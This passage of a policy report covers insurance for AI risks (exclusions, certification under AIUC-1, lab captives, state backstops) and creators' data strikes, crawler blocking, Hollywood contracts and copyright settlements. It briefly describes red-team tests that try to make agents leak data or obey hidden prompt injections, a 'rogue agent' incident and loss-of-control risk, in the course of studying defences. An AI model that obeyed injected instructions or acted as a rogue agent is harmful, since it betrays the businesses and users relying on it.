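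A chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, also makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look more complete than it is. It compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "excluded". But a business needs only one policy to pay for each loss, so even if every risk were fully covered by exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still be exclusions. The chart does show real gaps, because some of the risks aren't covered by any ordinary policy.

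### Whether an exclusion stops anyone from using AI

CSIS argues that an activity a business can't insure is often "effectively prohibited". This is most plausible where a customer, lender or law requires proof of insurance. Gallagher advises construction firms to check whether their contracts with building owners depend on cover that the AI exclusion has removed. A builder without that cover might have to stop using AI on the project or lose the work.

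Other firms could ignore the exclusion. Suppose an AI agent saves a company $500,000 a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so a large company would accept the risk without insurance. A company worth $5 million might accept it too, because it could lose no more than it has and its victims would bear the rest. The exclusion then doesn't stop the deployment or make it safer, and the people harmed are worse off than if the company had been insured.

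The available evidence doesn't show that exclusions have stopped companies from deploying AI. CSIS, PYMNTS and Insurance Journal name no company that cancelled an AI project because of one. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, but the finding didn't cover insurance. More businesses in Ramp's card records were paying Anthropic in October than in May, although the exclusions had been available since January. Insurers add exclusions when policies renew, so some effects may not have appeared yet.

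In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Buyers can also object to exclusions when they renew their policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions might make an insurer's policies less attractive.

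An exclusion for AI losses can make a firm more careful, since it must pay for its own accidents. But the exclusion also means that no insurer is checking the firm's AI or telling the firm what to fix.

### The cover on offer

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly includes AI losses, on stated conditions. This table follows CSIS's account of who sells it.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Highest reported limit | Terms |
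|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system performing below an agreed level | Not given | Insurer and customer agree the accuracy or error rate in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented answers, regulatory breaches | $25 million | Two Lloyd's of London syndicates back the policies |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million | Agent must pass certification, with retests every quarter |
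| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Not given | For medium and large companies that use it |
| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Not given | Only for companies that develop or run their own models |

The insurer CFC added AI wording to seven existing types of policy in June 2026. Underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, now ask how a company governs its AI before agreeing to cover the company. Limits on specialist AI policies range from $2 million to $50 million, and annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, according to PYMNTS.

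AXA XL's terms exclude companies that use somebody else's AI service, such as ChatGPT, though these are the most common kind of customer. An insurer can inspect a model that its customer built, but a small firm can't show an insurer how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Small firms that rely on such services are therefore the hardest to insure, and they also have the least influence over AI labs.

### AIUC-1, a standard tied to insurance

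The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies and insures AI agents. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. In an interview with Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared its role to car crash testing, which is done by independent bodies rather than by carmakers such as Toyota.

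Its standard, AIUC-1, covers six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The audit firm Schellman sets out how a company gets a certificate:

1. AIUC works with the company to fix gaps in its policies, working practices and software.
2. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents. The tests try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, produce harmful output, use its tools unsafely or obey instructions hidden in the material it reads (prompt injection).
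3. An outside auditor, such as Schellman, collects evidence that the company's controls meet the standard.
4. If the company passes, AIUC issues the certificate.

At least every three months afterwards, third parties must check whether the agent gives harmful answers, strays outside its purpose or produces other high-risk output, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Harmful answers include dangerous advice, bias, deception and offensive content. Quarterly tests make sense because agents are improving quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, agents tested once a year could be taking on tasks eight times as long by the next test.

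An AIUC-1 certificate shows buyers that somebody has tried to make the product fail, which an ordinary management certificate such as ISO 42001 does not. It can also put pressure on suppliers. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents to other businesses, became a named policyholder in February 2026. But the certificate covers only the agent, not how a lab trained the underlying model or whether the lab could contain that model during its own tests.

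AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It wrote the standard, helps companies prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that depends on it. Trout and colleagues defend this kind of arrangement in general terms, arguing that ordinary testing firms have too little money at stake, whereas an insurer that approves a bad product has to pay the claims.

That defence is weaker if another insurer pays most of the claims. Armilla, for example, sells policies that other insurers back. If AIUC worked the same way and earned a 15% commission on a $200,000 premium, it would make $30,000 by certifying a doubtful agent, while the insurer behind the policy could face a claim for millions. That insurer might end the arrangement after a few such claims, but serious failures may be rare enough that this takes years. An outside auditor helps with the paperwork, but AIUC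 runs the technical tests, which matter more for safety.

Some US states are trying to separate these roles. Connecticut will license up to five independent verifiers of AI systems in a pilot starting in July 2027, and courts can give weight to their findings. The idea came from Fathom, a non-profit. Fathom also sponsored the CSIS paper and has a co-author on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so neither publication is an independent endorsement of the idea.

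### Cover that insurers never meant to give

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* appeared in July 2026. AIUC staff led it, and its 37 authors include one researcher from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The paper states that its authors and their employers do not necessarily endorse all of its claims.

Its main subject is silent cover, where a policy covers a loss only because nobody thought to exclude it. An insurer that wrote a cyber or professional liability policy before AI agents existed may have to pay when an agent deletes a client's records, though it never charged for that risk. The paper cites another source's figure that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in such policies. This is probably a rough estimate, since the paper also quotes an observation that insurers don't know their exposure because they haven't asked customers about AI.

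Some critics point out in Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, that AIUC has a commercial interest in making ordinary policies look inadequate. AIUC's estimate that insurance could affect $200 billion of US economic output over ten years also deserves caution, because AIUC took an International Monetary Fund forecast and raised and lowered the US readiness score by amounts it chose itself.

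The paper also includes evidence that is less convenient for its sponsor. AIUC calculates that from 2023 to 2025 recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The paper cautions that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But the largest claims have grown. A tribunal made Air Canada pay C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, while a Minnesota solar company is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search results.

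The paper calls exclusions a "healthy market correction" because insurers can't price a risk that sits unnoticed in old policies, but it recommends replacing what the exclusions remove with cover that explicitly includes AI losses. It also recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, such as outages and defects. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses connect to their own software, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

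This advice makes sense for an insurer, but it would remove most of the pressure on the labs. An insurer that doesn't pay for a lab's mistakes has no financial reason to make the lab prevent them. It could press only its customers, over how they set up and supervise their agents. Separating the lab's mistakes from the customer's could also be hard, since a wrong answer may come from the model or from the customer's instructions, and nobody can tell which without detailed logs.

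After the Hugging Face break-in, a review written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs told companies to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, an insurer might refuse to pay for what a rogue agent did. Eleven days before OpenAI's admission, ISO had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

### How the labs insure themselves

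If insurers covered the labs directly, they could set conditions for the companies that make the models. OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Reuters in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). One person said the amount was much lower, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might have to pay.

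Even $300 million is about two days of OpenAI's revenue at its autumn 2026 run rate, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in one copyright settlement. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not have enough capacity for AI model providers, meaning they would not commit enough capital. The report is from October 2025, and the labs may have bought more coverage since.

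Both labs have considered paying claims with investors' money. OpenAI has also discussed setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, according to PYMNTS. Large companies routinely use captives, which can save tax and set money aside for claims. But with a captive, no outside insurer can refuse cover until the lab improves its testing. An outside insurer has some influence only if the captive buys insurance for its own losses.

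Restricting access to a dangerous model can also make a lab harder to insure. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, so underwriters could not examine it. Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, concluded that underwriters were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

### What cyber insurance did for security

People in the industry expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Early cyber policies in the late 1990s offered narrow cover and low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers removed hacking and data losses from general policies and sold separate cover for them. Large breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax supplied data on losses, and the separate cover became a market worth billions of dollars a year. In 2019 Lloyd's ordered its insurers to state in each policy whether it covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues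 recommend the same rule for AI.

Cyber insurance sales have grown, but a 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that the insurance had largely failed to improve security, according to a CSIS summary. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required few security measures and enforced them unevenly. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks.

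CSIS responds that cyber insurers failed because they could not see inside their customers' systems, never pooled data on incidents and had no common standard to audit against. It wants governments to help supply all three for AI. This is plausible, but the paper is inconsistent about the insurers' record, because it claims elsewhere that their requirements determined what corporate cybersecurity looked like in practice.

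Cyber insurance may have improved since. Trout and colleagues describe insurers scanning customers' systems from outside and getting security data from cloud companies, instead of using yearly questionnaires that customers often answered wrongly. They suggest that AI labs could similarly report how much AI a policyholder uses. This would help insurers set prices, but they would then depend on the labs for information about risks that the labs help create.

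The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. In May 2026 they argued that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies were already paying some claims and a separate market would grow as it had for cyber. They may well be right about the supply of cover, but Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism is that cyber insurers do too little to demand better security, and the same could happen as the AI market grows.

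### Why ordinary insurance fails for the largest losses

Insurance works because independent losses average out. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million AI loss. The table uses invented numbers to compare failures that happen separately with a single flaw in a model that all the firms use.

| | Firms fail separately | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
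| Claims in an ordinary year | Roughly $80 million to $120 million | None |
| Claims in a very bad year | About $130 million | $10 billion |

If the failures are separate, premiums of $130 million a year and a modest reserve would nearly always cover the losses. If all the firms share one flaw, the insurer would need 77 years of the same premiums to collect $10 billion, and the flaw could appear in the first year. Insuring more customers who use the same model increases the loss in the worst year.

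A single very large claim can exceed everything an insurer owns, even when losses are not correlated. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. The larger catastrophes include engineered pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. Their worst-case scenario starts with about $100 billion of direct damage and grows to several trillion dollars as insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI. Rosanes stressed that this is not a forecast. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the loss of terrorism cover froze construction projects until the government stepped in.

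### Compulsory and state-backed cover

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Each lab would then have an outside insurer with a reason to inspect it. But if a law required $10 billion of cover and insurers would sell only a few hundred million, no lab could legally operate. Governments would therefore have to either require less cover, which would be too little for a catastrophe, or arrange for someone other than insurers to provide the rest.

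The American system for nuclear accidents, created by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, shares the cost in layers. Each operator's own cover pays first, then the whole industry contributes, and the federal government stands behind both. CSIS reports that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, a $100 billion catastrophe would divide like this:

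| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| First layer, private cover | $0.5 billion |
| Fund paid for by the industry | $20 billion |
| Government | $79.5 billion |

The first layer would pay only 0.5% of the damage, so it would give the lab at fault a weak incentive to avoid disaster. The industry layer matters more because rival labs would share a $20 billion bill for one another's mistakes, so they would want to inspect one another. Nuclear operators did something similar after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they set up a body to accredit and inspect plants. An insurer owned by the operators also rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply, though federal regulators were also watching the plants.

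CSIS doubts that the approach used for nuclear power would transfer easily to AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, while a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different ways at once. A law would have to define which losses count as one AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. But this objection applies mainly to deciding when the government pays. Requiring the labs to carry insurance would be simpler, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

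A government backstop could also encourage recklessness if it costs the labs nothing. Trout and colleagues warn that the federal programme for terrorism insurance, created in 2002, works in practice as a subsidy. A government could instead charge labs for the backstop and charge less to those that pass outside tests, which would give them a financial reason to be safer. It could also use cheap cover simply to speed up the adoption of AI. China took that approach in its guidelines of March 2026, in which it asked insurers to support AI and other priority technologies with help from a national reserve.

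## Creators and publishers who withhold their work from AI companies

Creators can try to withhold the material that AI companies use to train their models. Researchers call a coordinated refusal a data strike. Since 2023 creators have blocked crawlers, deleted old posts, stopped work at film studios and gone to court. Their largest single payment by far has come through the courts, but hardly any of them have asked for safer models.

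### What happens to a model when people withhold data

*Data Leverage* (2020), by the computer scientist Nicholas Vincent, Li and colleagues, distinguishes strikes that withhold new data from strikes that delete old data. Deletion does little unless the company also retrains its model, because the model keeps what it has learned. Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete the model too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

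In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated a strike by users of a film recommender, a program that predicts which films each user will like. They trained it on a million ratings by 6,040 people, then retrained it without a random group's ratings. They measured the share of films people had rated at least four stars that the program put at the top of their lists. That share was 77.4% with all the data and 76.7% when 30% of users went on strike.

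That loss is larger than it looks, because a program that ignored personal tastes and ranked films by their average rating would have scored about 76.0%. The strike therefore removed half of the improvement from personal data. If the same 30% had stopped using the service altogether, the score would have dropped to 53.9%, mostly because the company could no longer recommend films to them.

The researchers repeated the test with 20 million ratings. The table shows how much of the benefit of personalized recommendations disappeared when 30% of users went on strike.

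| Who lost | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users, strikers included | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

With the larger dataset, the strikers suffered most of the damage, because the program no longer had data on their tastes and gave them generic lists. Chatbots mostly don't work this way, so a novelist who keeps her books out of Claude's training data gets much the same answers from Claude as anyone else. The row for people who did not strike therefore better indicates what authors could achieve, which on the larger dataset is very little.

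The reason is that each extra piece of data adds less than the one before. In an invented example where a model's error rate falls by a fifth every time its training data grow tenfold, losing 10% of the data would raise its errors by only about 1%, and losing half would raise them by 7%. But a group that produces most of the data on one subject can make a model noticeably worse at that subject. When half of the horror fans in the simulation went on strike, recommendations for the other horror fans got worse by 0.24%, about seven times as much as for everyone else.

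Giving data to a rival may work better than withholding it. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company and a small competitor on four tasks, including sorting images and spotting abusive comments. If 20% of users gave the competitor their data, it got at least 80% of the way to the performance it would have had with everyone's data. If 30% of users did this and also deleted their data from the large company, the deletion closed at most another 5% of the gap. Like a buycott, this approach relies on a rival that behaves better. The researchers used tiny models because they had to retrain each one dozens of times, so the results can't be applied directly to ChatGPT.

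### Whether language models miss the publishers who opted out

In a closer test on language models, a Swiss team (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*) trained two small models from scratch on a large public collection of web text. The first was trained on the whole collection. For the second, the team removed every site that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, which cut the collection by 8%. On ten tests of general knowledge, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

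News was easy to replace because other sites republish it. After researchers removed the sites that had opted out, the share of documents containing passages that matched New York Times text fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. About three-quarters of the overlap remained, on websites the newspaper doesn't control.

The team did find that the model trained without the withheld sites was worse in a few areas: answering questions based on tables and lists, and spotting claims written to mislead it. In a separate experiment, models also did noticeably worse on medicine when trained without material from major medical publishers, who, like the horror fans, hold material that few others have.

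These models were far smaller than commercial ones. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment tested a change in the mix of text, not a shortage. A lab that had already used most of the good text available might be harmed more by losing publishers' work.

### Telling crawlers to stay away

Most websites use robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit which parts of the site. Website owners have used it since 1994, but it cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

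*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit led by Shayne Longpre, is the best-known study of website restrictions on AI crawlers, though it is now dated. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the audit found that these restrictions covered almost none of the text in large training collections in April 2023 and more than 5% a year later. Among the most actively maintained sites, they covered more than a quarter.

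Restrictions have since become common. By July 2025, almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, though some of those rules allowed it, according to Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025). In 2026, 12.7% of 11,100 leading pages barred AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% barred all bots, according to Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026*. Only 1.8% explicitly allowed AI crawlers. Zyte sells web-scraping services, but I see no obvious reason for it to exaggerate how many sites block bots.

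Some kinds of bots obey robots.txt more than others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profit web archive Common Crawl obeyed it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another study that found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some scrapers falsely identified themselves as someone else's. Bots also obey stricter instructions less often, according to the research review in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

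Page fetchers, which load a single page when somebody asks a chatbot a question, comply with publishers' restrictions much less often. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, counts every request to a closed page as a breach. Such requests made up 13.26% of AI bots' traffic in the second quarter of 2025, four times an earlier level, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025). By the fourth quarter they made up 30%, according to Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren't slowing web scraping*.

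In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs* (2026). This doesn't show that compliance has improved, because the figure is a share of fetchers in one region, while the older figures are shares of all AI bots' requests.

Some of these breaches are stated company policy. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its page fetcher because a person started the request, and Perplexity takes the same position. Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey robots.txt. All these measurements also miss scrapers that pose as human visitors, which may matter most.

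Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt the publisher. News publishers that did so lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to a study from Rutgers and Wharton that PPC Land describes.

### Blocking, charging and paywalls

Websites can block AI crawlers as well as ask them to stay away. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can refuse a bot's connection. Since 15 September 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and page fetchers, but not search crawlers, from pages with advertisements on newly registered sites. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research finding that many creators want this kind of protection but few had set it up themselves, so a default probably protects more of them than another optional setting would.

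Google is the hardest company to refuse because its main crawler collects pages for both search and AI training. Under Cloudflare's new rules, a site that blocks training also blocks that crawler unless the owner opts out, so it risks disappearing from Google search. TollBit found that Google sends publishers about 678 human visitors for every one who arrives from an AI application. A single newspaper can't give up that traffic, but Cloudflare is pressing Google, on behalf of millions of sites, to run separate crawlers for search and training.

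Charging AI companies for content has moved more slowly. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system in which a site sets a price per page and a crawler must agree to pay before it gets the text. A year later Cloudflare moved towards paying publishers when an AI answer uses their work. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and others, lets a site publish its prices and conditions in a form that software can read. The standard still depends on AI labs choosing to comply. *terms.txt* makes the same criticism of older permission files, describing them as declarations with no enforcement behind them.

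A paywall keeps out crawlers that don't have a subscription, but subscribers can still copy the text and other sites can republish it. Neither adding a paywall nor deleting old posts removes copies made while the text was free to read. Common Crawl, for example, follows a site's crawling rules when it visits, so pages it collected before the owner objected stay in its archive, which goes back to 2008.

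Courts have not settled how far a website may go to block bots that act for a user. In August 2026 a US appeals court threw out a temporary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent, which worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI.

### Programmers and artists who tried to withdraw their work

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. In May 2024 it agreed to supply its content to OpenAI, and some contributors deleted their best answers or replaced them with protests. The company restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Contributors had published under a licence they can't revoke, so the company was probably within its rights. AI labs had probably copied the answers years earlier.

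The site's volunteer moderators had done better the year before. In June 2023 many of them stopped work because the company had told them not to remove most answers they suspected an AI had written. After about two months of talks, the company agreed on grounds for removing such answers and promised to keep releasing the site's data to the public. The company needed the moderators' work every day, but it already had the work that contributors later tried to take back.

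A much larger withdrawal happened without any protest. A 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. People had begun asking the chatbot instead. This left AI labs with fewer new answers, but nobody could offer to end it in return for a concession.

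Visual artists have tried to make their work harmful for AI models to train on. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in 2024. Glaze alters an image's pixels slightly so that a model misreads the artist's style, and Nightshade teaches the model false associations, such as that a dog looks like a cat. In 2025 another team published LightShed, a tool that detects and removes these changes. Artists can still make scraped images harder to use, but they need new defences each time somebody finds a way around the old ones.

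### What Hollywood's writers and actors won

The Writers Guild of America had much more bargaining power. Its members went on strike against the film and television studios for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main disputes. In May, the guild published its demands and the studios' replies, which showed that the studios had rejected the AI proposals and offered yearly meetings about technology.

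| Writers' demand in May 2023 | Contract of September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI may not write or rewrite scripts | Won. AI output does not count as a writer's work |
| Studios may not use AI output as source material | Won, so it can't reduce a writer's credit or pay |
| Nobody may train AI on the writers' scripts | Not won. The guild kept the right to argue that the law or the contract already forbids it |

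The studios also agreed to tell writers when material they receive came from AI, and not to force them to use it. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike for 118 days that year and won rules that require consent and payment before a studio makes or reuses a digital copy of a performer. A studio that wants a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one must notify the union and negotiate. The actors did not win a ban on training either.

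The guilds succeeded because the studios needed new scripts and performances, which an archive couldn't supply. One contract also bound all the major studios, so none of them could gain by holding out. US law lets unions bargain jointly over pay and conditions, but independent authors or publishers who agree on a price risk breaking competition law.

But the guilds were bargaining with companies that use AI, not with the labs that train it. The studios own most of the scripts, so usually only they can sue over copying. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 to protect their own characters.

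### How lawsuits turned refusal into payment

A creator's refusal is worth money only if ignoring it is expensive. US copyright law allows a court to award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that somebody wilfully copies without permission, even if the owner can't prove a loss. It also permits some copying as fair use, especially when the result is very different from the original. The labs' main defence is that training is this kind of fair use.

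In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. But he held that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use, and the case was heading for trial in December.

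Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars because so many books were involved, according to Thubron, in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). It pays about $3,000 per book, four times the usual minimum award, but authors split this with their publishers, and lawyers take $101.6 million from the fund.

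Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $5 billion when it settled in August 2025, so the $1.5 billion settlement equaled about three and a half months of sales. At its October 2026 run rate, it equaled one week of sales. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but does not have to retrain or withdraw any model. Authors can still sue over what its models write, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic to pay $1.5B to authors and creators over AI training*. About 350 authors rejected the deal, some hoping to win more on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026).

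The settlement penalized Anthropic for how it got the books, so it does little for an author who does not want AI trained on their work. On Alsup's reasoning, a lab can buy one copy for $20, scan it and train on it even if the author objects. The settlement cost Anthropic 150 times as much per book. But his ruling doesn't bind other courts. Another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta the same week but suggested that training would often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works. Music publishers are seeking $3 billion from Anthropic, and similar cases against OpenAI, Meta and Google continue.

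This uncertainty gives labs a reason to buy licences. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times, which has been suing OpenAI since 2023, licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Such sums help a newspaper, but News Corp's roughly $50 million a year is only about 0.1% of OpenAI's annualized revenue. Even on sites with AI licensing deals, the rate at which people clicked through from AI tools fell from 8.8% to 1.33% during 2025, according to Digiday.

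### What the labs answer, and who else pays

After the settlement, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, stressed that the ruling on fair use still stood, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. OpenAI told a British parliamentary committee that training leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". OpenAI was arguing that it should be allowed to use the material, but its claim also implies that creators would have great power if they all refused together. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that nearly all creators would have to take part.

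Labs can also fall back on the text they already have, but it won't include next year's news, which is partly why they pay for current articles.

AI companies can also respond to withheld work by using synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output. Later research found that keeping the original human text in the mix largely prevents this. Synthetic data therefore seem to help labs get more use out of the human writing they already have without fully replacing it, which makes a strike less effective but not pointless.

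Withholding work may hurt open research more than it hurts the AI labs. A university can't pay News Corp $50 million a year or collect millions of users' chats. University researchers often rely on Common Crawl, and a site that bars all bots to keep out OpenAI also bars Common Crawl and scholars who study the web. Researchers who publish their data can also be caught ignoring an opt-out, while a lab that keeps its data secret usually can't. The Swiss universities behind Fan and colleagues' study chose to honor opt-outs when training their open model, Apertus, and excluded even pages collected before a site opted out.

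The text that remains may also be less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Together with the Swiss result on misleading claims, this suggests that a strike by careful publishers could make chatbots slightly easier to fool, which would harm the people who use them.

### Boycotts of things made with AI

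Consumers can also refuse the finished product. The clearest measured case I know of is Duolingo, a language-learning app. In April 2025 its chief executive declared the company "AI-first", and it launched 148 courses built with generative AI. Angry users urged one another to delete the app. Over the year to the second quarter, daily users still grew by 40% and revenue by 41%, but user growth was at the bottom of the company's forecast, and the chief executive partly blamed the backlash.

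That effect was small, and it affected a company that uses AI, not one that develops it. If Duolingo had given up AI altogether, the labs would have lost one customer.

### Whether anyone asked for safer models

These campaigns hardly address safety. The Hollywood contracts cover credit, consent and pay, and the authors' settlement pays for past copying. Tens of thousands of people have signed the best-known artists' petition since October 2024, but it objects only to training without a licence. None of these includes a demand that labs test their models for dangerous abilities. The actors' rules on digital copies come closest to addressing safety, because they also protect performers from being faked, though only by the studios.

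Some of the same people did care about catastrophic risks. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 Hollywood figures urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against such risks, but he vetoed it. They were lobbying as citizens, though, and did not offer the labs their work in exchange for testing. An author who gave up $3,000 for better tests would share the benefit with everyone, so authors face the same free-riding problem that discourages business customers.

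Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) come closest to a plan in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They propose that journalists, researchers and artists pool their data in organisations that negotiate for them. The terms could include reporting duties and limits on how a lab uses its models. They ask competition authorities to declare this legal and AI safety groups to fund it. They argue partly that, without such bargaining, wealth and power will concentrate among a few actors who ignore safety. That prediction is speculative, and they name no group that has won reporting duties or limits on model use.

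If a group did try, it would do better to sell a continuing supply than an archive. Once a lab has trained on an archive, the publisher has little left to threaten it with. A publisher that supplies new articles every day could stop if the lab failed to publish its test results.

Medical publishers look best placed to put pressure on AI companies by withholding their work, because losing medical material had the clearest effect in the Swiss experiments. So far, academic publishers have sold access instead. The owner of Taylor & Francis expected about $75 million from AI licences in 2024.

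Vincent and colleagues also point out that withheld work can be used to test AI models. A model can score well on a test because it saw the answers in training, so a reliable test needs material that the lab has never had. A hospital could keep its unpublished cases from the labs and give them to independent testers, and a publisher could do the same with its unreleased papers.
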